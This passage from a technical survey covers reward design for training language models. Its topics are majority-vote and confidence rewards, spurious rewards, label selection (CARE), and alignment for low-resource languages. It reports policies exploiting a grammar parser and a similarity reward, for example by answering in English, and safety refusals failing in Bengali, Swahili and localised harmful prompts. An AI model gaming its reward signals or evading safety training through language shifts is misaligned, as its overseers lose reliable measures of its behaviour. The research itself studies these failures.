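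They conclude that online methods, including GRPO, learned to exploit Greynir, because success with Greynir rose while success with Stanza fell. GRPO's success with Stanza fell by only one point in a single run, which could easily be chance. An online version of DPO lost four points, which is more suggestive.

The Danish results are stronger: the rate of successful parses with Stanza rose by 13 points, and speakers rated the grammar 0.7 points higher. The Danish experiments also show why the reward needs several parts. Without the vocabulary term, the final model was much worse at predicting ordinary Danish text, and with plain pass-or-fail labels, its output parsed no better than the original model's. Swedish training that started from the Danish model improved grammar about as much as training from scratch and preserved fluency better.

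One round of SAGA takes two to four hours on a single GPU, so a small team could realistically use it. But training on grammar alone can damage other skills. On an Icelandic reading test, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.5% to 14.3%. Parsers also enforce the standard written language, so they may penalise dialect.

AI judges were not an obvious substitute for the parser, because two of them gave different results on the same 25 Icelandic pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 preferred SAGA in 83% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred it in 54%.

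### Eight answers and a vote

A maths verifier needs a known correct answer to every problem. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces those answers with a vote. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each problem and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of the 64.

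*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem on which the vote picks the wrong answer. Four people play a series of two-player games. Carl finishes with five wins and no losses, James with four wins and two losses, and Saif with one win and six losses. Ted has four wins, and the model has to work out how many losses he has. Every game has one winner and one loser, so the 14 wins mean there are also 14 losses, and Ted has 6 of them.

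Suppose a policy samples eight answers, of which five are 6 and the others are 3, 4 and 10. A majority vote picks 6. GRPO then gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29, the same as it would with a reference answer.

In the example itself, the eight answers included only one 6. Two were 3, two were 4, one was 10 and two had no readable answer. The software broke the tie in favour of 3:

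| Answer | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Advantage with the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (two answers) | 1 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| 4 (two answers) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| Unreadable (two answers) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.58 | +2.65 |

The update makes 3 more likely and 6 less likely. It also pushes harder towards the wrong answer here than it pushed towards the right one when five answers agreed. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) explains why. If a share f of the answers match the vote, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of

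$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

so the weakest majorities get the strongest push. If only 2 of 64 answers agree, the advantage is 5.6. The paper's remedy is to give no positive reward when agreement is weak.

Sampling more answers doesn't help if the policy's most common answer is wrong. If the policy answers 3 on 30% of attempts and 6 on 20%, a vote over more samples will select 3 more reliably. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

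### The gains from voting

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The table shows accuracy before and after training on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems of mixed difficulty.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% |
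| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.8% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 51.0% |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote. This is possible because the labels come from the policy's own votes, which improve as the policy improves.

Some of the gain may come from shorter answers rather than better mathematics. With a smaller Qwen model, average answer length on the easiest MATH-500 problems fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have run out of space before giving an answer. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and by 17 on the hardest.

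On AIME, only 37% of the Qwen model's initial votes were right, but 92% of the rewards based on them were. Zuo and colleagues explain that when a vote is wrong, most wrong answers still differ from it, so they correctly get a reward of 0. But the model solved only about 13% of the problems, so giving every answer a 0 would already have been right about 87% of the time.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a better explanation. Wrong votes on different problems push the policy in largely unrelated directions, so in a large batch these errors mostly cancel. The paper tested this by corrupting true labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged, while flipping the same share according to a single rule destroyed it. A probe that always prefers longer letters fails for the same reason. Training with true labels still produced better results than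 training with votes.

### Confidence as the reward

Voting works only when software can tell that two answers are the same. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which avoids this requirement by rewarding the policy for being confident. It measures confidence by self-certainty, which is how far the policy's probabilities for the next token are from being equal, averaged over the answer. If only four tokens existed, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would score 0.43, while 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% would score 0.05.

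Software could compute this score for a letter as easily as for a sum, but a policy can be confident in a rude letter. Confidence can mislead in mathematics too. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) found that Intuitor's self-certainty can keep rising while accuracy falls. Because the score is an average, it can also hide a few very uncertain tokens, and the reasoning may go wrong at one of them.

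### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues compared voting with four confidence rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using about 17,000 maths problems. At first, voting did as well as training with true answers, or slightly better. Then accuracy fell while the reward from the vote kept rising.

The five rewards failed in different ways. Voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, as log-probability rewards tend to. The other two rewards, which favored low average uncertainty, led to repetition because repeated text is easy to predict. Changing the batch size or the number of sampled answers delayed the decline, but training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

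Their theory explains why. If the majority answer has a probability of p, the exact solution of the RLHF objective raises it to

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β at 1, an answer that starts at 25% rises to 48%, then 71%, then 87%, whether or not it is correct. In practice, each update moves the probability only part of that distance. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward, the policy's most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, training increased the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

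Wang, Lu and colleagues tested the cause of the collapse more directly by removing every problem with a wrong vote. Training became stable, which suggests that wrong votes cause the collapse. This is not a practical remedy, because finding the wrong votes requires the true answers.

He et al. found that small training sets prevented collapse, even when all the initial votes were wrong, because training changed the policy less broadly. This may be why the original experiments, which used 30 to 500 problems, looked so stable.

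### Models that improve with random rewards

In 2025 researchers found that some models improve even when their rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

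A random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so its updates should cancel on average. One explanation is that clipping stops them from cancelling. An unlikely token soon reaches the clipping limit of a 20% relative increase, but a token with a probability of 90% never can, because its probability would exceed 100%. This favours whatever the policy already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style resembling code, which may help it on these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the policy's output less varied, without providing useful information.

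Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. Random rewards might then help it recall answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this idea on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced lasting gains, but random or incorrect rewards did not.

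*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) repeated the comparison using incorrect rewards and six benchmarks. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters improved substantially, while Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 did not. The paper attributes this to memorised answers, although it found weaker signs of memorisation in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5-Math.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain all the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* cites such gains outside the Qwen family, and it treats the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that none of its datasets are listed as training sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but such a list can't rule out copies elsewhere on the web.

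These results weaken the most striking evidence for voting, which comes from the same Qwen model on the same MATH-500 test. Llama's 15-point gain is more convincing because random rewards didn't help Llama much. A team that tries voting should also train once with random rewards and test on problems written after the model's release.

### Buying true answers where the vote is untrustworthy

If a few wrong votes cause most of the damage, a team can pay for the true answers to just the problems with those votes. Wang, Lu and colleagues built CARE to find these problems. The policy writes eight answers to each problem, and a small network estimates how likely the vote is to be right, using the policy's internal activations, the answers' lengths and how widely the answers vary.

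In most of the maths runs, CARE kept the vote as the label for the quarter of problems with the most trustworthy votes, and reduced the weight of those labels according to their estimated risk of error. For the remaining problems, a second network estimated how much the true answer would change the advantages. CARE obtained true answers for the problems with the largest expected change, up to 20% of the batch, and discarded the rest. In a batch of 64 problems, about 16 keep the vote, 13 get a true answer and 35 are discarded.

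CARE measures the change as the distance between the two columns of advantages, counting each of the eight answers separately. In the example about Ted, this is 4.4. If none of the eight answers had been correct, the true answer would have given them all a reward of 0, and the distance would be 2.8. CARE therefore favours problems where the policy sometimes finds the correct answer but a wrong one wins the vote. This is sensible because a true answer that matches none of the samples gives GRPO nothing to reinforce.

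The table shows average accuracy over six maths benchmarks after training on 17,398 problems:

| Labels | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true answers chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, 20% true answers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

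CARE closed 88% of the gap between using votes and using true answers with the largest model, and 55% with the 4-billion-parameter model. On a set of logic puzzles, using votes lowered the largest model's accuracy from 12.4% to 9.4%, while CARE raised it to 91.0%, close to the 92.7% reached with all the true answers.

Adding true answers for randomly chosen problems helped very little when the remaining wrong votes stayed in the training set. Random selection and the other simple selection rules did better when the training set contained only the problems with true answers. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from discarding doubtful problems, which requires no extra labels.

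The 20% budget could also require people to solve up to 40% of the problems. It applies to every batch, so each of the two passes over the data uses about 3,480 true answers, or nearly 7,000 in total, and the second pass may select different problems from the first. Wang, Lu and colleagues define success by the best checkpoint in each run, and finding it requires more problems with known answers.

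CARE took only 8% more training time than random selection, but a run with the 4-billion-parameter model still needed 22 hours on eight large GPUs. No experiment shows that CARE's small networks could learn to recognise bad votes from 400 true answers.

### Using 500 answers on a checkable task

A small team with a checkable task could instead have people solve 100 problems, sample answers from its model, and see how often the vote is right. If the vote is right on 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 71% to 87%. The team could then train briefly on a few hundred unlabelled problems and stop when accuracy on the 100 solved ones begins to fall. The reward from the vote keeps rising, so it can't show when to stop. The other 400 solved problems could go straight into training with their true answers.

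A team that wants politer letters can't train this way, but it can still use a program to discard answers in the wrong language or over the length limit, so that people don't spend any of their 500 comparisons on them.

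## Languages and communities with little preference data

A program can check the length and language of a letter whether it is in English, Swahili or Tibetan. Most of the other methods need people to label pairs, a judge that reads the language well, natural text to train on, or public preference data that roughly matches what users want. Smaller languages often lack several of these.

### Why the usual methods weaken

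Norwegian has about five million speakers, but it lacks instruction data written by native speakers. For *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) hired five students to compare answers in Norwegian, and each spent 15 to 20 hours on 300 pairs. For languages with fewer speakers, there are fewer people who could be hired to do this work.

In languages with little preference data, an AI judge has the same biases as in English and may also misread the text. Scores based on a model's own probabilities also become less informative. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more probable safe answers were than unsafe ones under several models. For Llama 3.1, the gap in average log-probability per token was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali, so a method that took its labels from those probabilities would get almost no signal in Bengali.

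The usual substitute for native data is machine translation, which tends to produce translationese, text that is understandable but follows the habits of the source language. A Norwegian ending a message would write "sees neste gang" (see you next time), whereas "jeg vil se deg neste gang" copies the English "I will see you next time" word for word. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) compares machine translations with idiomatic versions written by people, and the smaller multilingual models it tested tended to prefer the translationese. Rewarding a model for its own confidence could therefore make its Swedish worse.

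Translation can also damage the content. For *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (2024), evaluators rated machine-translated instructions in languages including Võro and Livonian, and flagged answers that no longer fitted the instruction. The paper concludes that translation can be feasible in some cases but is "far from ideal". In a translated preference pair, such a mismatch could make the preferred answer the worse one.

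Some languages also take more computing resources to process. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to drop news articles longer than 1,024 tokens to save memory, because the Qwen models' tokeniser splits Tibetan into so many tokens.

A community's preferences may differ from those in the standard datasets, and the PRISM results suggest that aligned models represent such preferences less clearly.

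### Fluent Norwegian from a judge that lacks it

Samuel and colleagues avoided translationese by never training their model on translated answers. They started from NorMistral, an 11-billion-parameter model made by further pre-training Mistral Nemo on data that included Norwegian text. They fine-tuned it for one pass on 1,000 English prompts and answers, which was enough to teach it to respond to a user without damaging its Norwegian.

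All further training used the policy's own answers. Each step used 128 prompts from the English dataset No Robots, which a translation model had translated into Norwegian. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the 12-billion-parameter chat version of Mistral Nemo scored them out of 10. The judge's instructions covered qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness but did not target fluency. It could also read the dataset's English answer to the prompt. The update used GRPO's advantages, with a KL penalty but no clipping.

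Suppose the policy writes eight Norwegian letters to the professor, and only one proposes a new deadline. The judge can identify that letter even though it couldn't write a natural one itself. The policy's Norwegian is fluent, so it trains on fluent text whichever letter the judge picks.

Samuel and colleagues compared this on-policy model with its judge, Mistral Nemo, and with a model fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on answers from the same dataset, which a 72-billion-parameter model had translated. The five native speakers read answers to 100 prompts that Norwegians had written. They preferred the on-policy model to the fine-tuned one in 67.5% of comparisons and to Mistral Nemo in 91.8%.

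These win rates count a tie as half a win. About a third of the comparisons with the fine-tuned model were ties, so the 67.5% corresponds to roughly 51 wins, 33 ties and 16 losses. The 95% confidence interval for that win rate is about 60% to 75%. Both models wrote fluent Norwegian, and most of the difference came from occasional translationese in the fine-tuned model's answers. The annotators were told to ignore accuracy and completeness, so the result doesn't show which model is more helpful.

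### Changing the judge, the examples and the translator

Samuel and colleagues trained a fluency scorer so they could test more versions of the recipe. Its training data paired language learners' sentences with corrected versions, and Norwegian sentences with copies machine-translated into English and back. The scorer agreed with the annotators' shared preferences 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than individual annotators did. It learned to give machine-translated text lower scores, so it could exaggerate the harm from translation, but it ranked the three main models in the same order as people did.

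They then trained policies with eight different judges, including these four:

| Judge | Judge's reading comprehension | Judge's fluency | Trained policy's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 87.5 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 89.6 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 90.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| Mistral Large, 123 billion | 90.0 | 83.4 | 94.2 |

Across all eight, the correlation between the judge's fluency and the policy's was only 0.07, so a team can choose a judge for how well it understands the language and ignore how well it writes. But every judge scored at least 86% on the Norwegian reading test, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge understands the language poorly, which is more likely in Livonian or Tibetan.

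Even a small number of translated answers reduced fluency. When Samuel and colleagues translated the 1,000 English examples used at the start, the final policy's fluency fell from 94.2 to 91.0, a larger drop than the spread across the eight judges. Training for four passes over the English examples instead of one lowered it to 92.8, a drop small enough to be chance.

In a longer run, fluency rose from 87.5 to about 93 within 50 steps and then stayed there. It started low mainly because the model tended to answer in English. Fine-tuning on translated answers instead lowered fluency as training went on. Samuel and colleagues cite similar results by Kunz for Swedish.

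A better translator reduces the loss of fluency from training on translated answers but does not eliminate it. A model fine-tuned on answers from the 72-billion-parameter translator scored 85.7 for fluency, compared with 68.2 when the answers came from a small traditional translation model. The larger translator explicitly supports Norwegian, but many smaller languages have no comparable translator.

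### What the Norwegian recipe took from outside

The training used no Norwegian preference labels and no Norwegian answers except the policy's own, but it still depended on a good deal of outside material. The Norwegian pre-training matters most, because the later stages only preserve the fluency it provides. They cannot supply that fluency for a language with too little native text for pre-training.

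The recipe used translated prompts, a judge that a company had already aligned, and human-written English answers as a guide for the judge. With a reference answer, the judge mostly has to check whether the Norwegian text serves the same purpose, which is easier than deciding from scratch what a good answer contains. The recipe may work less well on prompts without a reference answer, such as questions about local matters that no English dataset covers.

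It also takes far more compute than DPO. Each step used 1,024 rollouts. At Hydra-PPO's speed, one GPU would take nearly two hours per step, or about four days for 50 steps. Samuel and colleagues trained all the model's parameters and ran the judge on separate machines. A team with one 80 GB GPU would need adapters and a smaller or compressed judge.

### Borrowing preferences from other languages

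If no judge is available, a team can try to reuse preferences that people expressed in another language. The simplest way is to score answers in the target language with a reward model trained on another language, which requires no preference labels in the target language. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) tested this on summarisation and open-ended dialogue, both with reinforcement learning and by picking the highest-scoring of several answers. People and language models both preferred the resulting answers to those of the unaligned model, and a reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. These results suggest that much of what makes a summary good doesn't depend on its language.

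A team with a few labels in its own language can combine them with other languages' data through meta-learning, which looks for a starting point that adapts quickly. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, applied it to both reward models and DPO. Their DPO version makes a temporary copy of the policy and gives it one DPO step on pairs from one language, say Spanish. It then measures the copy's loss on other Spanish pairs and uses the result to adjust the original weights. Over many languages τ, this minimises

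$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta;\tau);\,\tau\big)\right]$$

where θ stands for the policy's weights and α is the size of the temporary step. Ordinary multilingual training minimises the average loss before any adaptation, while this objective minimises the loss after one step of it. The policy then trains on the target language with normal DPO.

Lin, Son and colleagues tested meta-learning on eight target languages. With 100 preference pairs in the target language, it improved win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines. The gains were clearest for a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. For BLOOM, which has 7.1 billion parameters, the results were similar to the baselines or better. The advantage shrinks with more labels. At 40,000 pairs, ordinary multilingual training gave BLOOM a win rate of 73.7% in French, compared with 71.4% for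 meta-learning, and it also did better in Catalan and Romanian.

The choice of source languages seemed to matter little. A model adapted to French about equally well after meta-training on Romance languages, on a group including Vietnamese and Arabic, or on one including Chinese and Bengali. But French has plenty of written text, and BLOOM's pre-training was multilingual, so the experiment imitates a shortage of preference labels without the shortage of text that usually comes with it. Reward models trained on the full preference dataset, rather than people, judged all the answers.

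### English answers as a guide

Other methods put English answers and target-language answers side by side. Cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation (CRPO), from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, starts with an English preference pair and its translation. For a prompt in Swahili, it ranks the four answers like this:

1. the preferred answer in Swahili
2. the preferred answer in English
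3. the rejected answer in Swahili
4. the rejected answer in English

A polite letter in Swahili therefore ranks above a polite one in English, which ranks above a rude one in Swahili. Four answers give six comparisons. The loss applies DPO's log-ratios to all six, gives more weight to those that matter most to the ranking, and adds a supervised term on the preferred Swahili answer.

Lee, Kim and colleagues had a GPT-5 model translate 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback into each of five languages. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the supervised model. In each cell, the first number is for DPO on the same English and translated pairs, and the second is for CRPO.

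| | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 57.8 / 64.2 | 60.2 / 62.5 | 55.7 / 62.8 |
| Indonesian | 57.9 / 63.8 | 59.2 / 68.0 | 56.0 / 66.8 |
| Korean | 54.3 / 63.0 | 65.0 / 68.5 | 51.5 / 62.9 |
| Swahili | 38.6 / 44.1 | 46.2 / 61.8 | 28.0 / 50.8 |
| Bengali | 34.9 / 37.5 | 34.8 / 53.9 | 24.6 / 48.7 |

CRPO beat DPO in every test. But on Swahili and Bengali, DPO's win rate against supervised training alone was below 50% in all six tests, and CRPO's was in three, which means that preference training made the model worse. Translated preference pairs were least reliable where they were most needed. The same GPT-5 model translated the training data and judged the results, so a bias towards translated-sounding text could show up as an improvement.

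LaCoMSA (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) needs only the same prompts in each language, not translated answers or preference labels. It relies on a finding that a model's middle layers represent texts with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever their language. The model answers a prompt ten times in English and ten times in, say, German. Each German answer gets a score s, the average similarity between its middle-layer activations and those of the English answers.

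Used alone, this reward has an obvious loophole, because answering the German prompt in English gives a high similarity. Tran and colleagues therefore compute a second number, φ, from the final layer. It is positive if the answer looks more like typical German text than typical English text, and negative if the reverse is true. With their settings, the reward is

$$s \cdot \sigma\big(0.5\,(\varphi - s)\big)$$

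Suppose an English answer has a similarity of 0.8 and a φ of −0.3, and a German answer has a similarity of 0.7 and a φ of +0.3. Their rewards are 0.29 and 0.32, so the German answer ranks higher despite its lower similarity. DPO then trains on pairs of high- and low-reward answers.

Two rounds with 3,000 prompts per language raised the average length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.3% to 19.1%. The share of answers in the right language rose from 81% to 91%, which probably accounts for part of the gain. Without the language factor, the win rate fell to 6.4%, and the model answered almost every German, Spanish, French and Russian prompt in English.

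The choice of benchmark nearly hid the model's failure to answer in the language of the prompt. After one round without the language factor, only 30% of the model's answers on a Russian conversation test were in Russian, yet the score GPT-4o gave them rose from 6.0 to 8.2 out of 10. Teams should always measure the language of the answers separately.

Tran and colleagues tested only English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. Their method assumes that the middle layers already represent the target language well, which is least likely for languages with the least text.

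*CM-Align* (2025) uses an English answer as the reference when it builds preference pairs in other languages, so every mistake in that answer passes into the pairs for all of them. On mathematics problems, a randomly chosen English answer was right 81% of the time, and one chosen by majority vote was right 91%.

### Semantic rewards for Tibetan

Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Tibetan–Chinese translation and on writing headlines in Tibetan, a language that current models handle poorly. After a short supervised stage on 5,000 examples, they used GRPO with about 90,000 translation pairs for the first task and about 15,000 headlines for the second. The reward uses a separate embedding model to measure how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference text, so a different wording with the same meaning can still score well.

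The answer earns up to 1.5 points for similarity above a threshold and another 1 point if a program finds no mixing of scripts. The script check was needed because the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese without it. Since the points are added together, a mixed answer with a nearly perfect meaning can earn almost 1.5 points, more than the 1 point for a purely Tibetan answer with the wrong meaning. The check is therefore not a hard constraint, although Zhang and colleagues call it one.

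They compared the result with supervised fine-tuning on all the same data:

| | Translation, supervised | Translation, GRPO | Headlines, supervised | Headlines, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Preferred by GPT-5.2 | 59% | 34% | 35% | 51% |
| Chinese reading test afterwards | 41.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

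Supervised training was clearly better for translation. GRPO was better for headlines, at least according to GPT-5.2, and preserved more of the model's Chinese. This split makes sense because good headlines can vary more than good translations.

The explanation is less certain. Supervised training scored higher on similarity in meaning, even though GRPO was rewarded for it, which suggests that GRPO had not learned as much. GRPO used a fortieth of the learning rate and made one pass over the data instead of three. Gentler updates cause less forgetting whatever the reward, and Zhang and colleagues did not test supervised training with comparably gentle updates. Also, no Tibetan speakers took part in the evaluation.

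The method needs no preference comparisons, but it does need other scarce data: a reference text for every prompt and enough parallel text to train the model that measures meaning.

### Language gaps and value gaps

All these transfer methods address a language gap, where a model can answer a question well in English but can't understand it or write the answer well in another language. In a value gap, the model writes the language perfectly but its users want a different answer.

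Suppose the students at one university call their professors by their first names and find long apologies insincere. In an English preference dataset, a formal, apologetic letter is labeled as better than a short, friendly one. Even a flawless translation into the students' language keeps that label, so the policy learns to write the letter these students like less.

Translation works well for preferences that most people share. For example, a letter that proposes a new deadline is more useful than one that doesn't, in both Norwegian and English. CRPO transfers these shared preferences, but it also transfers the preferences about tone and etiquette in UltraFeedback. LaCoMSA ties answers even more closely to English, because it gives a lower reward to any answer whose meaning differs from the English ones, even when there is a good local reason for the difference. Tran and colleagues acknowledge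 that it may miss culturally grounded meanings.

Meta-learning can better reflect local preferences because its last stage trains on preference pairs from the target language. If local people label them, even 100 pairs could shift the policy. Lin, Son and colleagues didn't test this because their dataset was derived from an English instruction set.

Bilingual speakers can help a team find out which gap it has by comparing the same two answers in English and in translation. If they agree with the original label in English but not in translation, the problem is the translation. If they disagree with it in both languages, the team has a value gap and needs its own labels.

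### Safety training that does not carry over

The best-documented failures of transfer concern safety. Zhao and colleagues translated 100 safety-related questions from English and counted how often models that their makers had already aligned failed to respond safely:

| | English | Chinese | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9% | 22% | 15% | 55% | 57% |
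| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0% | 9% | 4% | 24% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 13% | 9% | 20% | 69% | 98% |

The questions were the same in every language, so the gap is mostly due to language. Some of the failures may be confused replies rather than harmful ones, because Zhao and colleagues counted only a meaningful refusal as safe in their main tests. An irrelevant reply in broken Swahili would also count as a failure.

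Other work finds the same pattern. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that safety training mainly helps languages that were well represented in pre-training. *LSR* (2026), a study of West African languages, cites an earlier result in which RLHF reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. How closely languages are related may matter more for refusals than it did for general helpfulness in Lin, Son and colleagues' tests.

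Zhao and colleagues' method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), uses the model's English behaviour as the target. It trains the policy until the gap in log-probability between safe and unsafe answers in each language matches the gap in English, while keeping the model's representation of English text nearly unchanged. They used 100 preference pairs, translated into six languages. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, MPO reduced Llama 3.1's average failure rate from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO reduced it to 14.7%. In Swahili, MPO reduced the rate from 37.8% to 10.8%, while DPO reduced it only to 37.1%.

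Those tests used translated prompts, so they can't detect a value gap. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) argues that earlier evidence overstated safety transfer because it relied on literal translations. Its dataset, LoDNA, covers four African languages and pairs literal translations of harmful prompts with versions that express the same harm the way local people would. Researchers had found that aligned models represent refusal similarly across languages, but this pattern did not hold for LoDNA's localised prompts. A model can therefore pass a translated safety test and still miss a threat or insult that any local reader would recognise.

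### What community data changes

Local people can supply prompts that no translator would produce, as LoDNA's localised prompts show. They can also overrule labels made elsewhere and notice faults that an AI judge overlooks. The evidence that involving them improves testing is much stronger than the evidence that it improves training. None of these studies trained a model on a community's own comparisons and then asked that community to judge the result, though Galatolo and Beloucif's probe for young people in Africa came closest.

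Collecting such data on a small scale is affordable, although finding suitable annotators may be harder than paying them. At the Norwegian annotators' pace of three to four minutes per pair and wage of 236 Norwegian kroner an hour, 500 comparisons would take 25 to 33 hours and cost between 5,900 and 7,900 kroner.

A team with a language gap should spend its labels mainly on testing, starting with a test of whether a candidate judge agrees with native speakers. If the judge does, the team can train on its model's own answers, as Samuel and colleagues did. A team with a value gap has to train on its annotators' comparisons, because no outside judge or translated dataset contains the missing preferences. In both cases, annotators should record separately which answer reads more naturally and which one they would rather receive. With a single overall label, the team couldn't tell whether people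 had rejected an answer for its grammar or for its advice.
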